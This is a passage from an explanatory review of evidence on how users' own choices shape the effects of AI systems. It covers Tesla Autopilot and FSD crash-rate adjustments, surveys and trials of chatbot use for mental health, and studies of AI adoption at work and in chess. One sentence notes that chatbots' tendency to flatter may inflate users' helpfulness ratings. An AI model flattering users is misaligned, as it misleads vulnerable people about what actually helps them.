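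Cicchino found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, but she did not rule out an effect. The mileage data did not separate highways from other roads, so she divided the crashes on each type of road by total miles. If owners of cars with partial automation did more of their driving on highways, their crash rate there would look too high and their rate on slow roads too low, which could hide a real benefit. The crash counts were also small, with only 69 highway lane-departure crashes among Nissans that had partial automation.

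By contrast, Nissans with emergency braking alone hit the car in front about half as often on highways as those without it. That closely matches estimates for other manufacturers. Emergency braking does not depend on a driver choosing the right moment to switch it on.

Lennox, Scully and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about partial automation in *Assessing the Impact of Driver Assistance Technology*, where they reviewed the crash studies published up to that point and found that all of them pointed to lower risk. The Nissan results also point to lower risk on highways, but the slow-road comparison shows why this alone does not establish that the system is responsible. If careful people buy partial automation, or people use it mainly on easy stretches of road, studies will keep finding fewer crashes with it whether or not it prevents any.

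Even a very good partial automation system could prevent only a small share of all crashes. Cicchino estimates that 6% of police-reported crashes in 2021 were interstate crashes of the kinds such a system might prevent. If drivers used it for half their interstate miles, it could prevent at most about 3% of police-reported crashes, including crashes that emergency braking or lane-keeping would have prevented anyway. Partial automation could also cause crashes. Cicchino cites studies in which drivers using it looked away from the road more often and for longer.

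### Adjusting Tesla's crash rates

Tesla has published crash rates for Autopilot, its partial automation system, since 2018. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) examined the reports up to early 2021. On average, Teslas using Autopilot had 43% fewer crashes per mile than Teslas driven manually with safety features such as emergency braking.

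A study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas, suggested that 93% of Autopilot miles were on freeways, compared with 30% of manual miles. Goodall treated every road with a speed limit of at least 55 miles per hour as a freeway. In a national study of 3,500 drivers, crashes were 2.01 times as common per mile on other roads as on freeways. Goodall used these figures to calculate what the Autopilot and manual crash rates would be if 28% of the miles in each group were on freeways, as in the national study.

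In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If f is its crash rate on freeways, then

> f × (0.93 + 0.07 × 2.01) = 23.9, so f = 22.32
>
> adjusted rate = 22.32 × (0.28 + 0.72 × 2.01) = 38.6

The manual rate rises only from 48.8 to 49.5, because the manual miles already had nearly the national mix of roads. Autopilot's advantage that quarter falls from 51% to 22%. Across all 11 quarters, the adjusted advantage averages 10%, and in two of them Autopilot has the higher adjusted rate.

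This applies the reweighting method from clinical trials to miles instead of people, and it has the same weakness. It assumes that Autopilot's freeway miles were as risky as other freeway miles. But drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or leave a freeway, and both are riskier than staying in lane. The data on road use also came largely from the Boston area. The remaining 10% could therefore be too high or too low.

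Goodall also adjusted for age. People under 25 have the highest crash rate and make up 12% of American drivers, but less than 1% of Tesla owners. If Tesla's drivers had the same mix of ages as all American drivers, their crash rates would be about 11% higher. The adjustment raises the Autopilot and manual rates alike, so it matters only for comparisons between Teslas and other cars.

In January 2023, Tesla revised its past safety reports, combining the crash rates for manual driving with and without active safety features. For the first quarter of 2021, it had originally reported 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles with the features and 102.2 without them, and the revised report gave a combined rate of 101.6. Goodall (2024), in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, finds the combined rate surprising because emergency braking turns on automatically at the start of every drive,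 so nearly all manual miles should belong to the group with active safety features. In eight of 11 quarters, the combined rate was higher than both original rates, which is impossible unless the underlying data also changed. Goodall considers several explanations, including missing data, but the published figures are not enough to determine which is right.

Manual driving with safety features had about twice Autopilot's crash rate in the original report for that quarter, and nearly five times its rate in the revised one. Outside researchers cannot calculate the rates themselves from federal crash reports, because carmakers do not have to report how many miles people drive with the systems on.

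### The latest company figures

Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also works on city streets but still requires an attentive driver. Tesla's *Article 39*, an online dashboard that supports its application for European approval, is much more detailed than the old reports. Its table compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features. It counts major collisions, those that set off an airbag or a similar restraint, in North America from January to October 2025.

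| Road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD collisions per million miles | Manual collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 |

Across all roads, FSD had 61% fewer major collisions per mile than manual driving. With the same mix of roads as manual driving, the difference would be 48%. Road type therefore explains some of FSD's advantage, but much less than it explained of Autopilot's.

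The remaining 48% still partly reflects selection. Tesla acknowledges that it did not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or driving difficulty, and that these could influence when people use FSD. If drivers take over in heavy rain, those miles count as manual, which makes FSD look safer and manual driving look more dangerous. Tesla describes its results as associations, not causal estimates. The cars may differ too, because the FSD figures cover only those with a computer called Hardware 4, while Tesla mentions no such limit for the manual group.

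A crash can also end up in the manual group because the driver took over before impact. Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, while federal reporting rules use a 30-second window (Reuters, 2026). If a driver takes over from FSD in a bad situation and crashes ten seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual.

Tesla's most prominent claim compares FSD with the average American driver. According to Electrek, Tesla's safety page in 2026 gave one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD and one per 660,000 miles for the average driver, which makes FSD look eight times as safe. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had one major collision about every 2.2 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). FSD looks about 2.4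 times as safe as those cars.

The national average is a poor comparison for several reasons. Tesla calculates it from crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed, because it considers these the closest match in the federal data to its own major collisions. Many such crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. A University of Michigan statistician who analysed an earlier version of the claim for Reuters found that counting only airbag crashes on both sides reduced Tesla's advantage from about ten times to three. Even that figure partly reflects the difference between Teslas, which are about four years old on average, and all American vehicles, which average nearly 13.

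The way people use FSD is also changing. Motorhead (2026), a critic of Tesla, notes in the blog post *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. If FSD stayed as safe as it was in 2025 on each type of road, that shift alone would raise its overall collision rate by about 7%. A worsening overall rate therefore doesn't by itself show that the software got worse.

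Driverless taxis remove the driver's choice of when to use the system. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's taxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. Neither cautious owners nor drivers who switch the system off early can explain that gap, although Waymo still chooses where its cars operate. The number of crashes the taxis prevent also depends on which trips they replace, because a ride that keeps a drunk driver off the road prevents more harm than one that replaces a careful driver.

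## Vulnerable people and chatbots: who uses them and what follows

Harm from a chatbot is harder to count than car crashes because it can build up over months, out of the company's sight. The user alone decides when to talk, for how long and about what. Kempermann and colleagues' ratings suggested that the same advice is less safe for vulnerable people, but the team did not measure who asks for that advice or what happens to them. Researchers have since studied both questions, though mostly in separate groups of people.

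Surveys cannot identify vulnerable users in advance, so researchers instead ask about illness, distress or isolation, which are measures of prior risk. A depressed person may be easier to harm, but may also have more to gain from support late at night, when therapists are unavailable.

### Surveys of use for mental health

In American surveys, the share of people who use AI for their mental health ranges from 16% to 49%. The lowest figure comes from KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation. The highest comes from *ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support* (Rousmaniere, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed people with mental health conditions. The figures from two other surveys of adults, *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health* and *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026), and from a survey of adolescents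 and young adults, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), fall in between.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF | 1,343 adults, nationally representative | Seeking mental health information or advice from AI in the past year | 16% |
| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, from a panel built on random samples of households | Ever asking a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19% |
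| *Current Real-World Use* | Adults, in proportion to the population by age, sex and race | Using language models for mental health | 24% |
| Ueda and colleagues | 1,805 adults aged 18 to 49, from a commercial online panel | Discussing or dealing with mental health concerns on at least one day in a typical week | 35% |
| Rousmaniere and colleagues | 499 adults who said they had a mental health condition | Using tools like ChatGPT for mental health help | 49% |

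The policy brief *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* presents the 24% of adults who use chatbots for support alongside the 49% of people with existing mental health problems who do. The 49% comes from a survey by Rousmaniere and colleagues that included only people who had used a language model in the past year, according to the abstract of the published version, *Large language models as mental health resources* (2026). The 24% includes people who had never used one, so the two figures don't show that people with conditions are twice as likely to use a chatbot for support.

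That difference could account for the whole gap. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) found that 46% of adults in a large survey from spring 2025 had ever used AI. Nobody measured what share of people with conditions had used language models. If it was also about 46%, then about 22% of everyone with a condition (49% of 46%) had used a language model for support, slightly below the figure for all adults. If it was 70%, the result would be 34%.

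The KFF and Ueda figures show how much recruitment and wording matter. Anyone who uses AI for support every week has also used it in the past year, so Ueda's weekly share of 35% and KFF's yearly share of 16% cannot both describe the same population. Age explains part of the conflict, because Ueda and colleagues surveyed nobody over 49. But people under 50 are roughly half of American adults, so even if no older person used AI for support, KFF's figure would imply a yearly share of only about 32% among adults under 50, which is still below Ueda's weekly share.

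Recruitment probably explains some of the rest. SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* describes a representative sample reached online and by telephone. Ueda and colleagues invited members of a commercial panel to a survey about seeking help for mental health, and 70% of those who took part had seen a mental health professional at some point. They warn against treating their percentages as national estimates. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* gives the same warning about surveys of this kind, because estimates vary widely with the sampling method and the definition of support.

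Trends over time have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the team behind the youth survey, found that 13% of adolescents and young adults used AI for mental health advice in 2024. The rise to 19% a year later is large enough that most of it is probably real, but the team changed the wording slightly between the two surveys.

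### Comparing people within one survey

A better estimate comes from Ueda and colleagues, who asked everyone in one survey the same question about AI use and screened them for depression and anxiety. After adjusting for other recorded traits, they found that people with moderate to severe symptoms had 1.71 times the odds of using AI for support each week (95% confidence interval 1.36 to 2.15). Odds are the share who do something divided by the share who don't, so the ratio of the two adoption rates is smaller. Since 35% of the whole sample used AI this way, the result corresponds to about 43% of people with symptoms and 31% of people without, or 1.4 times the rate.

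Among the adolescents and young adults, 28% of those who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health had asked a chatbot for advice, compared with about 17% of the rest, as calculated from the overall figures (a ratio of 1.6). However, talking to a physician reflects willingness to seek help as well as illness, and a distressed teenager who has told nobody is counted in the comparison group. Of the young people who consulted chatbots, 63% had told nobody they had done so.

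The hypothetical tool described at the start did net harm once vulnerable people adopted it at more than 1.5 times the ordinary rate. A ratio of 1.4 is below that threshold and a ratio of 1.6 is above it. Because the threshold depends on invented effects, this comparison can't settle whether a chatbot does net harm, but it does show that differences in adoption of this size can matter.

Vulnerable people may differ from others more in how much they use AI than in whether they use it. In Ueda and colleagues' data, people who had thought about suicide in the past year were no more likely than others to use AI for support (odds ratio 1.03). But they had 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users, a group that included everyone who used it daily and people who used it for at least an hour three or four days a week. That works out to roughly 10% of people with suicidal thoughts and 4.5% of the others,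 a difference that would not have shown up if the survey had covered only whether people used AI. The sample contained only 99 heavy users, so the ratio is uncertain, but the difference remained under other definitions of heavy use.

Isolation did not show the same pattern. The 15% of respondents with no friend to confide in were, if anything, slightly less likely to use AI for support, and the difference could easily be due to chance. People outside the labour force had half the odds of using it compared with everyone else. An online panel may miss the most isolated people, so this is weak evidence about them, but it counts against the assumption that lonely people are always the first to adopt AI.

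The profile of users also depends on which kind of use a researcher counts. In Perlis and colleagues' survey, people who used AI daily for any purpose were more often male, well educated, well paid and urban. A low-paid worker with depression may be less likely than average to use AI at all but, if they do use it, more likely than other users to talk to it about feeling low.

### What a share of users can show

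*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which OpenAI published in October 2025, reports that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so adding the percentages would count some people more than once.

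For every million weekly users, 0.15% is 1,500 people. That is useful for deciding how much care to put into such conversations. But it is the share of users who are in crisis, and an adoption rate is the share of people in crisis who are users. To get from one to the other takes two more numbers:

> adoption among people in crisis = share of users in crisis × overall adoption / share of population in crisis

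In an invented population of a million people, 300,000 use a chatbot in a given week, and 0.15% of those users, or 450 people, show signs of suicidal planning. If 1,500 people in the whole population are planning suicide that week, 30% of them use the chatbot, the same rate as everyone else. If only 750 are, 60% of them use it, twice the rate of everyone else. The company would publish 0.15% in both cases. Estimating how many people in the whole population are planning suicide would require a survey of the general population that covered the same week and used the same definition of crisis, and no such survey exists.

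The 0.15% figure is uncertain. OpenAI points out that when a condition is rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose the true share is 0.05%, and OpenAI's system catches 90% of those users but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. The measured share would then be about 0.15%, and more than two-thirds of the people flagged would not be in crisis. The system can also undercount, because it cannot detect someone who is planning suicide but uses ChatGPT only to draft emails.

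### Depression among daily users

Perlis and colleagues surveyed 20,847 American adults in April and May 2025, and about 10% said they used AI every day. Respondents also completed the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about nine symptoms of depression over the past two weeks, scored from 0 to 27. A score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate depression, and 32.0% of daily users scored in that range, compared with 25.9% of everyone else.

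After adjustment for age, income, education and other traits, daily users had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. News reports can make this difference sound larger than it is. In the unadjusted figures, daily users were 24% more likely to be depressed, a difference of six people in every hundred. Their adjusted depression scores averaged about one point higher than those of people who never used AI. People who used AI several times a day scored no higher than those who used it once a day, though we would expect them to if each extra session did harm.

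The survey cannot show whether depression or AI use came first. Perlis and colleagues write that their results fit AI causing depression, depression causing AI use, or neither. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study*, the psychologist David Ellis suggested that something unmeasured, such as social isolation, could cause both. Another psychologist, Chris Ferguson, noted that depressed people tend to overestimate how much they use technology, which could create a link where none exists.

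The question about use was also very broad. It asked how often respondents used "artificial intelligence", so a programmer at work and a widower talking to a companion chatbot at night could give the same answer. When the researchers separated purposes, only personal use was associated with higher depression scores. *Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, found no link between overall frequency of use and depression. Students who used AI for company had slightly more symptoms, and those who used it to look things up had slightly fewer. Companionship doesn't seem to explain the whole pattern, because students who used AI for writing or programming also had more symptoms, and those links were a little stronger than the one for company. Differences this small probably reflect which students choose each use more than any effect of AI on them.

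Some direct evidence suggests that distress comes before dependence on AI. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health afterwards.

### Emulating a trial

Four months after publishing the survey, the same team tried to test causation directly in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026). In trial emulation, researchers first write down the randomised trial they would run if they could, including who may join, which treatments to compare, when follow-up begins and what to measure at the end. They then find people in existing data who would have qualified and group them by what they were doing on the starting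 date. They weight the groups to match on recorded traits and compare how each group fares afterwards.

This puts events in the right order, so a person who was already depressed at the start does not count as a case that AI caused. But the weights, like those applied to trials, cannot correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as support from friends.

Perlis and colleagues used survey waves from June 2024 to January 2025 to compare people who used AI at least several times a week with people who used it less or not at all. At follow-up, frequent users scored 0.18 points lower on the PHQ-9, with a 95% interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher. If the assumptions hold, that interval excludes an average increase of one point, which is roughly the difference between daily users and non-users in the later survey. The two numbers are not directly comparable because the comparison groups differ,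 but the most plausible reading is still that much of the earlier gap arose because people at higher risk of depression were more likely to use AI often. In remarks quoted in HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*, Perlis and colleagues also suggest that confounding may explain the earlier surveys' findings.

A serious weakness of the result is that only 3,109 of the 19,099 people surveyed at the start (16%) answered the second survey. Suppose frequent use raised the scores of one user in ten by 6 points and did not affect the rest, for an average increase of 0.6. If the people who got worse were half as likely as other users to answer the second survey, the measured average increase would be only about 0.3. Weighting can correct for dropout that depends on traits recorded at the start, but not for dropout caused by changes after the first survey.

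The team also used causal forests to look for groups who responded differently. This method repeatedly splits a sample by recorded traits to find where the effect differs. They found no significant variation (p = 0.81), but this is weak evidence that everyone responded alike. About 15% of the original sample were frequent users, so if they returned at the average rate, the analysis included fewer than 500 of them. If one in a hundred became severely depressed because of AI and gained 10 points, that would be about five people. They would raise the frequent users' average by only 0.1 points, and no method could identify them as a group. By the same arithmetic, if the other frequent users were unaffected, the interval is compatible with a 10-point rise in nearly 6% of frequent users.

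The data are also old, since follow-up ended in January 2025, nearly two years before the current models. In that sample, 15% of adults used AI at least several times a week, compared with 19% in the spring 2025 survey. The frequent users of 2024 were relatively early adopters, and people who have become frequent users since then may respond differently.

### Assigning people to a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the experiments on ordinary chatbot use. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which differed in format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or anything they liked). Loneliness and time spent with other people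 both fell slightly over the four weeks, but because every group used a chatbot, the researchers could not tell whether the time of year was responsible.

The study is often cited for finding that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after adjustment for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, and would look the same in the data as someone ChatGPT had made lonely.

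Random assignment would protect the comparisons between voices and topics from bias, but the estimates adjust for daily time, which the assigned voice itself affected. In these estimates, people who used a voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, and people given personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their own. If an expressive voice draws lonely people into longer conversations, then voice users and text users who talked for the same number of minutes are no longer similar groups. The effect on use may be the cleanest result. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice, so a design choice alone raised use by about 40%.

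In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games, for ten minutes a day over three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, the chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Replika users reported more desire for company and support than the word-game players after one week and after two, but not at the end.

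With fewer than 80 people per group, a trial like this can reliably detect only a fairly large effect, of around 0.45 standard deviations (a measure of how much people normally differ). It could easily have missed a smaller benefit or harm. Guingrich and Graziano also sorted the Replika users into a more vulnerable group of 31 and a less vulnerable group of 47, based on mental health conditions, loneliness, self-esteem and similar traits. The more vulnerable group did not report a larger impact on their social lives than the less vulnerable group. But participants judged the impact themselves, and 31 people are too few to show that vulnerability makes no difference.

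People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, and they mostly described those effects as good. This is another correlation inside a randomised trial, because participants were not randomly assigned to see the chatbot as humanlike. People who enjoy using it may rate both its humanlikeness and its benefits more highly.

### Evidence of benefit

The best evidence that a chatbot can help vulnerable people comes from a trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot that its developers trained in techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. This is the only trial discussed here that recruited people because they were unwell. Its 210 participants were adults who had clinically significant depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder (National Elf Service, *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*). *Exploring Real-World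 Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) reports that symptoms of all three had fallen after four weeks.

Bernaerts and colleagues add that reviews of AI mental health chatbots disagree. Some found that the chatbots reduce depression and anxiety compared with control groups, while another judged the evidence of effectiveness inconclusive. The larger problem is that few people use a product like Therabot. Among people who used chatbots for support in the Belgian samples that Bernaerts and colleagues surveyed, 87% of the general public and 96% of students used ChatGPT. A good result for a specially trained therapy chatbot shows that the technology can help, but not that a general assistant does.

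Users of general chatbots mostly find them helpful. Among the young Americans who had asked for mental health advice, 92% rated it somewhat or very helpful. The Belgian students were less positive. Of 73 who had used chatbots for support, 39 found them helpful, 10 found them unhelpful and the rest had no strong view. These ratings deserve some weight, since feeling less alone at a bad moment is a benefit whatever happens later. But they are weak evidence about later health, and McBain and colleagues suggest that a high rating may partly reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter.

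### People who chose a companion

Attachments to chatbots can last much longer than the weeks a trial covers. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in *Psychological Science*, reports on a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. Its findings depend on the measure of loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their use of social chatbots later became lonelier. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but their use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

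The authors suggest that loneliness may lead people to chatbots, which may then make it worse, but they urge caution because the analysis was exploratory. Caution seems right, because if chatbots were gradually cutting people off from others, the broader measure should have shown this too. A single question is noisier, but it might catch a change in feeling that a scale about friends and community would miss.

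Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, recruited 1,182 people who had chosen to use a companion. All had used Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, for more than a month. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey. How intensely people used the app at the start had no significant direct link with their well-being a year later, after adjustment for their initial well-being.

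There was an indirect link. Intensive users tended to remain intensive, and those using the app intensively at the second survey had lower well-being and spent less time with others in person. The estimated effect through continued use was small, with well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later for someone one standard deviation above average in intensity. Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbots displace human company, but they measured later use, time with others and later well-being in the same survey. The data would look the same if people who became depressed during the year stopped seeing friends and turned to the app.

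Dropout could have distorted these results, and the team took more care over it than most, using a two-step correction developed by the economist James Heckman. The first step uses what the researchers knew at the start to estimate each person's chance of returning. The second adds a term to the well-being model, which is largest for people who returned despite a low estimated chance of doing so. This term can correct the bias that arises if something unmeasured affects both returning and well-being.

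The correction works best with an instrument, in this case something that affects whether people return but not their well-being. The main candidate is the number of tasks each person had completed on Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them. This strongly predicted who came back, since about 95% of those who didn't return had left the site. But people who complete thousands of online tasks may also spend more time at home alone, which would make the correction inaccurate.

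People with higher well-being at the start were less likely to return, so the study did not simply lose its unhappiest participants. But it lost more of its most intensive users, about whom there is the least evidence.

A chatbot could also do harm by replacing professional care. In Ueda and colleagues' survey, 28% of the AI users who had ever seen a mental health professional said they had gone less often since they began using AI for support, while 14% had gone more often. Among heavy users, 51% had gone less often. Much of the reported drop comes from people who had already left treatment and might have left anyway. Among people still in treatment, 26% had gone more often and 16% less often. Respondents reported these changes from memory, and the survey doesn't show that AI caused them.

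### Isolated users and rare harms

The people at the centre of public concern are isolated, seek out a companion and spend hours a day with it. Trials that assign a chatbot to paid volunteers include few such people. Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial, only 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a final survey had kept using it at all, compared with 40 of 65 word-game players. This is reassuring about addiction in ordinary people, but it also means that about four-fifths of the chatbot group would not have used Replika for long by choice. If Replika affected only the kind of person who keeps using it, the average effect across the whole group would be less than a quarter of the effect on those people.

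Fang and colleagues' participants also spent less time with the chatbot than some people do outside a trial. They averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Of the 638 people in Ueda and colleagues' survey who used AI for support each week, 64 spent more than an hour on it on the days they used it. Reweighting the trial's results can't provide evidence about three hours of use a day, because no participant came close to that. Fang and colleagues did find that people who had used companion chatbots before the study were more dependent on ChatGPT by the end, which is a hint that people who seek out companions differ from other users. They may simply form attachments easily.

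For these users, the long follow-ups are more relevant than the trials because they cover people who chose to use a companion. They are also more open to bias, because whatever led people to that choice may also affect their outcomes. Random assignment avoids this problem, but it includes people who might never have chosen a companion.

Even if these studies were unbiased, they could all miss severe harms that are rare. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) describe how press reports of worsening delusions led to calls for research. Suppose a chatbot causes a psychotic episode in 1 of every 10,000 users a year. Among 100 million users, that is 10,000 people a year, but a four-week trial of 981 people would have less than a 1% chance of seeing even one case.

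Seeing one case would not be enough either, because some people become psychotic without AI. If 1 in 10,000 people became psychotic each year without a chatbot, and using one doubled that rate, a trial would need roughly 235,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Average scores on mood or loneliness questionnaires would hardly change, and someone in hospital is unlikely to fill in the follow-up survey.

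For the same reason, none of these studies would have detected a benefit as rare as one suicide prevented per 10,000 users a year. One of the 276 members of the public in Bernaerts and colleagues' survey did describe using a chatbot for suicide prevention.

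## Skill, judgment and the freedom to choose how to use AI

Workers, like chatbot users at home, often decide for themselves whether and how to use AI. Most studies of those decisions measure performance or learning rather than safety, so they are relevant here only because they show how users' choices change a tool's effect.

When researchers or employers assign AI to people, novices tend to gain most. *Who Uses AI (and How)?* cites a study of customer-support agents in which AI raised the productivity of less experienced agents by 30% to 35%, at least twice the average gain. It also cites three studies of writing and programming that found the same pattern. How much of that gain appears in ordinary work depends partly on whether novices want to use AI when they are free to choose.

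### Who takes up AI at work

Some of the best evidence on AI use comes from a survey of Danish white-collar workers, which Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked to official records of earnings, education and careers. According to Chicago Booth's *Which Workers Are Embracing AI?*, half of the workers had tried ChatGPT by the winter of 2023–24, and 32% were using it. Use ranged from 34% of financial advisers to 79% of software developers.

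Workers were 0.7 percentage points less likely to use ChatGPT for each extra year of experience, so use was more common among less experienced workers, who gain most in studies that assign people to use AI. But users already earned more than non-users before ChatGPT existed, which suggests that they were already good at their jobs. The survey measured the time people expected to save, not what they gained, so it can't show which pattern matters more.

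Expected gains poorly predicted who would use ChatGPT. Among workers who thought it could halve the time a task took, 50% to 60% did not intend to use it. Humlum and Vestergaard told some workers how much time experts thought it would save. These workers raised their estimates but were no more likely to adopt it. About 40% of workers said they needed more training, and 35% said their employer restricted use. In Roy's model these obstacles count against adopting, and they need not be smaller for the people who would gain most.

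Attitudes also affect who uses AI. *Who Uses AI (and How)?* describes a study of 595 Norwegian business students in which men were 25% more likely than women to be heavy users. The gap was widest for the highest-performing women. Women were more likely to see using AI as cheating and to give up on it if the first attempt didn't help, and these differences accounted for the whole gap.

### Free use in Kenyan businesses

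In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave people much more freedom than earlier experiments had. They recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya and randomly gave about half of them an assistant based on the language model GPT-4. Owners could message it on WhatsApp about any business problem, as often as they liked, and it usually replied with three to five suggestions. The other owners got standard business training guides. The team then surveyed both groups about their profits and revenue four times over two months.

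On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. In the 2024 draft, businesses that had been performing below the median did about 8% worse because of it, while the others did about 15% better. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10% and says only that high performers "may have benefited by over 15%". That caution is justified because, when Otis and colleagues correct for testing several effects at once in the online appendix, p = 0.02 for the loss but 0.09 for the gain. The evidence that the assistant hurt low performers is thus stronger than the evidence that it helped high performers.

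Differences in adoption explain almost none of this, because 90% of low performers and 86% of high performers sent the tool at least one question. The covariance between adoption and effect was therefore near zero, but the tool's effect differed between the two groups.

*Who Uses AI (and How)?* attributes the difference between high and low performers to the problems they chose, with low performers asking about harder and more open-ended ones. The later analysis contradicts this, finding that both groups asked about similar topics and received similar advice. Otis and colleagues also trained a model to predict from an owner's questions whether the business was a high or low performer, and it did no better than guessing. The published version instead attributes the gap to the advice that owners chose to implement.

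The average owner received about two dozen suggestions. Among low performers, 41% of those without the assistant described offering discounts or investing in advertising, and the assistant raised that share by about 12 points. High performers more often credited the assistant with changes specific to their business. One found an alternative power source for blackouts, and another started renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

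Discounts and advertising can't be the whole explanation. High performers *without* the assistant mentioned them 55% of the time, slightly more often than low performers with it. Perhaps a business with healthy profits can afford a price cut that a struggling one can't, or the low performers may have lost money for some other reason. Random assignment supports the comparison between owners with and without the assistant, but owners chose which suggestions to follow, and the analysis of those choices was exploratory.

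The experiment also contains a rough test of selection on effect. Before it began, 36% of the owners used ChatGPT at least once a week. If people choose AI because they benefit more from it, the assistant should have helped these owners more than the rest. The team found no significant difference. This evidence against selection on effect is weak because business results vary widely and frequent users who weren't given the assistant could keep using ChatGPT.

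### Which chess games players review

People also choose when to consult AI. *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) followed about 52,000 people on Lichess, a free chess website, through up to 50 games each against computer opponents. After any game, a player can choose to have Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, grade every move and show better ones.

Players asked for feedback on 15% of their games, and 71% of players never asked. They were more likely to ask after a win (21%) than after a loss (11%), even though a loss usually offers more mistakes to learn from. Stronger players were more willing than weaker ones to review their losses.

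Riedl and Bogert then looked at the accuracy of people's moves in later games, which averaged 88 on a scale from 0 to 100. In a simple analysis, past feedback made no difference overall. Each reviewed loss was associated with a rise of 0.05 points, and each reviewed win with a fall of the same size. These effects are tiny, since it would take 20 reviewed losses to gain one point.

Still, the simple estimates show how players' choice of which games to review could reverse the average effect. Players lost 57% of these games. If the estimates were causal, someone who reviewed every game would improve slightly, by 0.007 points per review. But players preferred to review wins, so only about 41% of the games they reviewed were losses, and the average review would have made them slightly worse, by 0.009 points.

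The simple estimates may not be causal, because motivated players may both review their losses and practise more. To remove this bias, Riedl and Bogert used two instruments. One was whether a player had used the feedback feature before, since people who don't know about it can't use it. The other was the number of games other people analysed that day, which should fall when the feature is down. With these instruments, the estimated effects of reviewing wins, losses and all games were zero. Riedl and Bogert conclude that motivated players would have improved just as much without AI.

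That may be true, but the correction is too weak to establish it. Trying the feature for the first time is itself a choice, and keen players probably make it sooner. The correction also includes a term for losses that the model fails to predict. Its coefficient is −5.17, and the paper's summary statistics imply a similar gap in accuracy, about 5 points, between lost and won games. This suggests that the term mostly records whether the player lost the game being scored. People lose because they play badly, so adjusting for the loss could hide a real improvement.

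The paper also concludes that AI widens the gap between strong and weak players, because strong players improve more per review (0.037 points, compared with 0.021 for weak players). These estimates are not corrected for self-selection. If feedback has no causal effect, as the corrected results imply, the gap would have widened even without feedback.

### Knowing one's own ability

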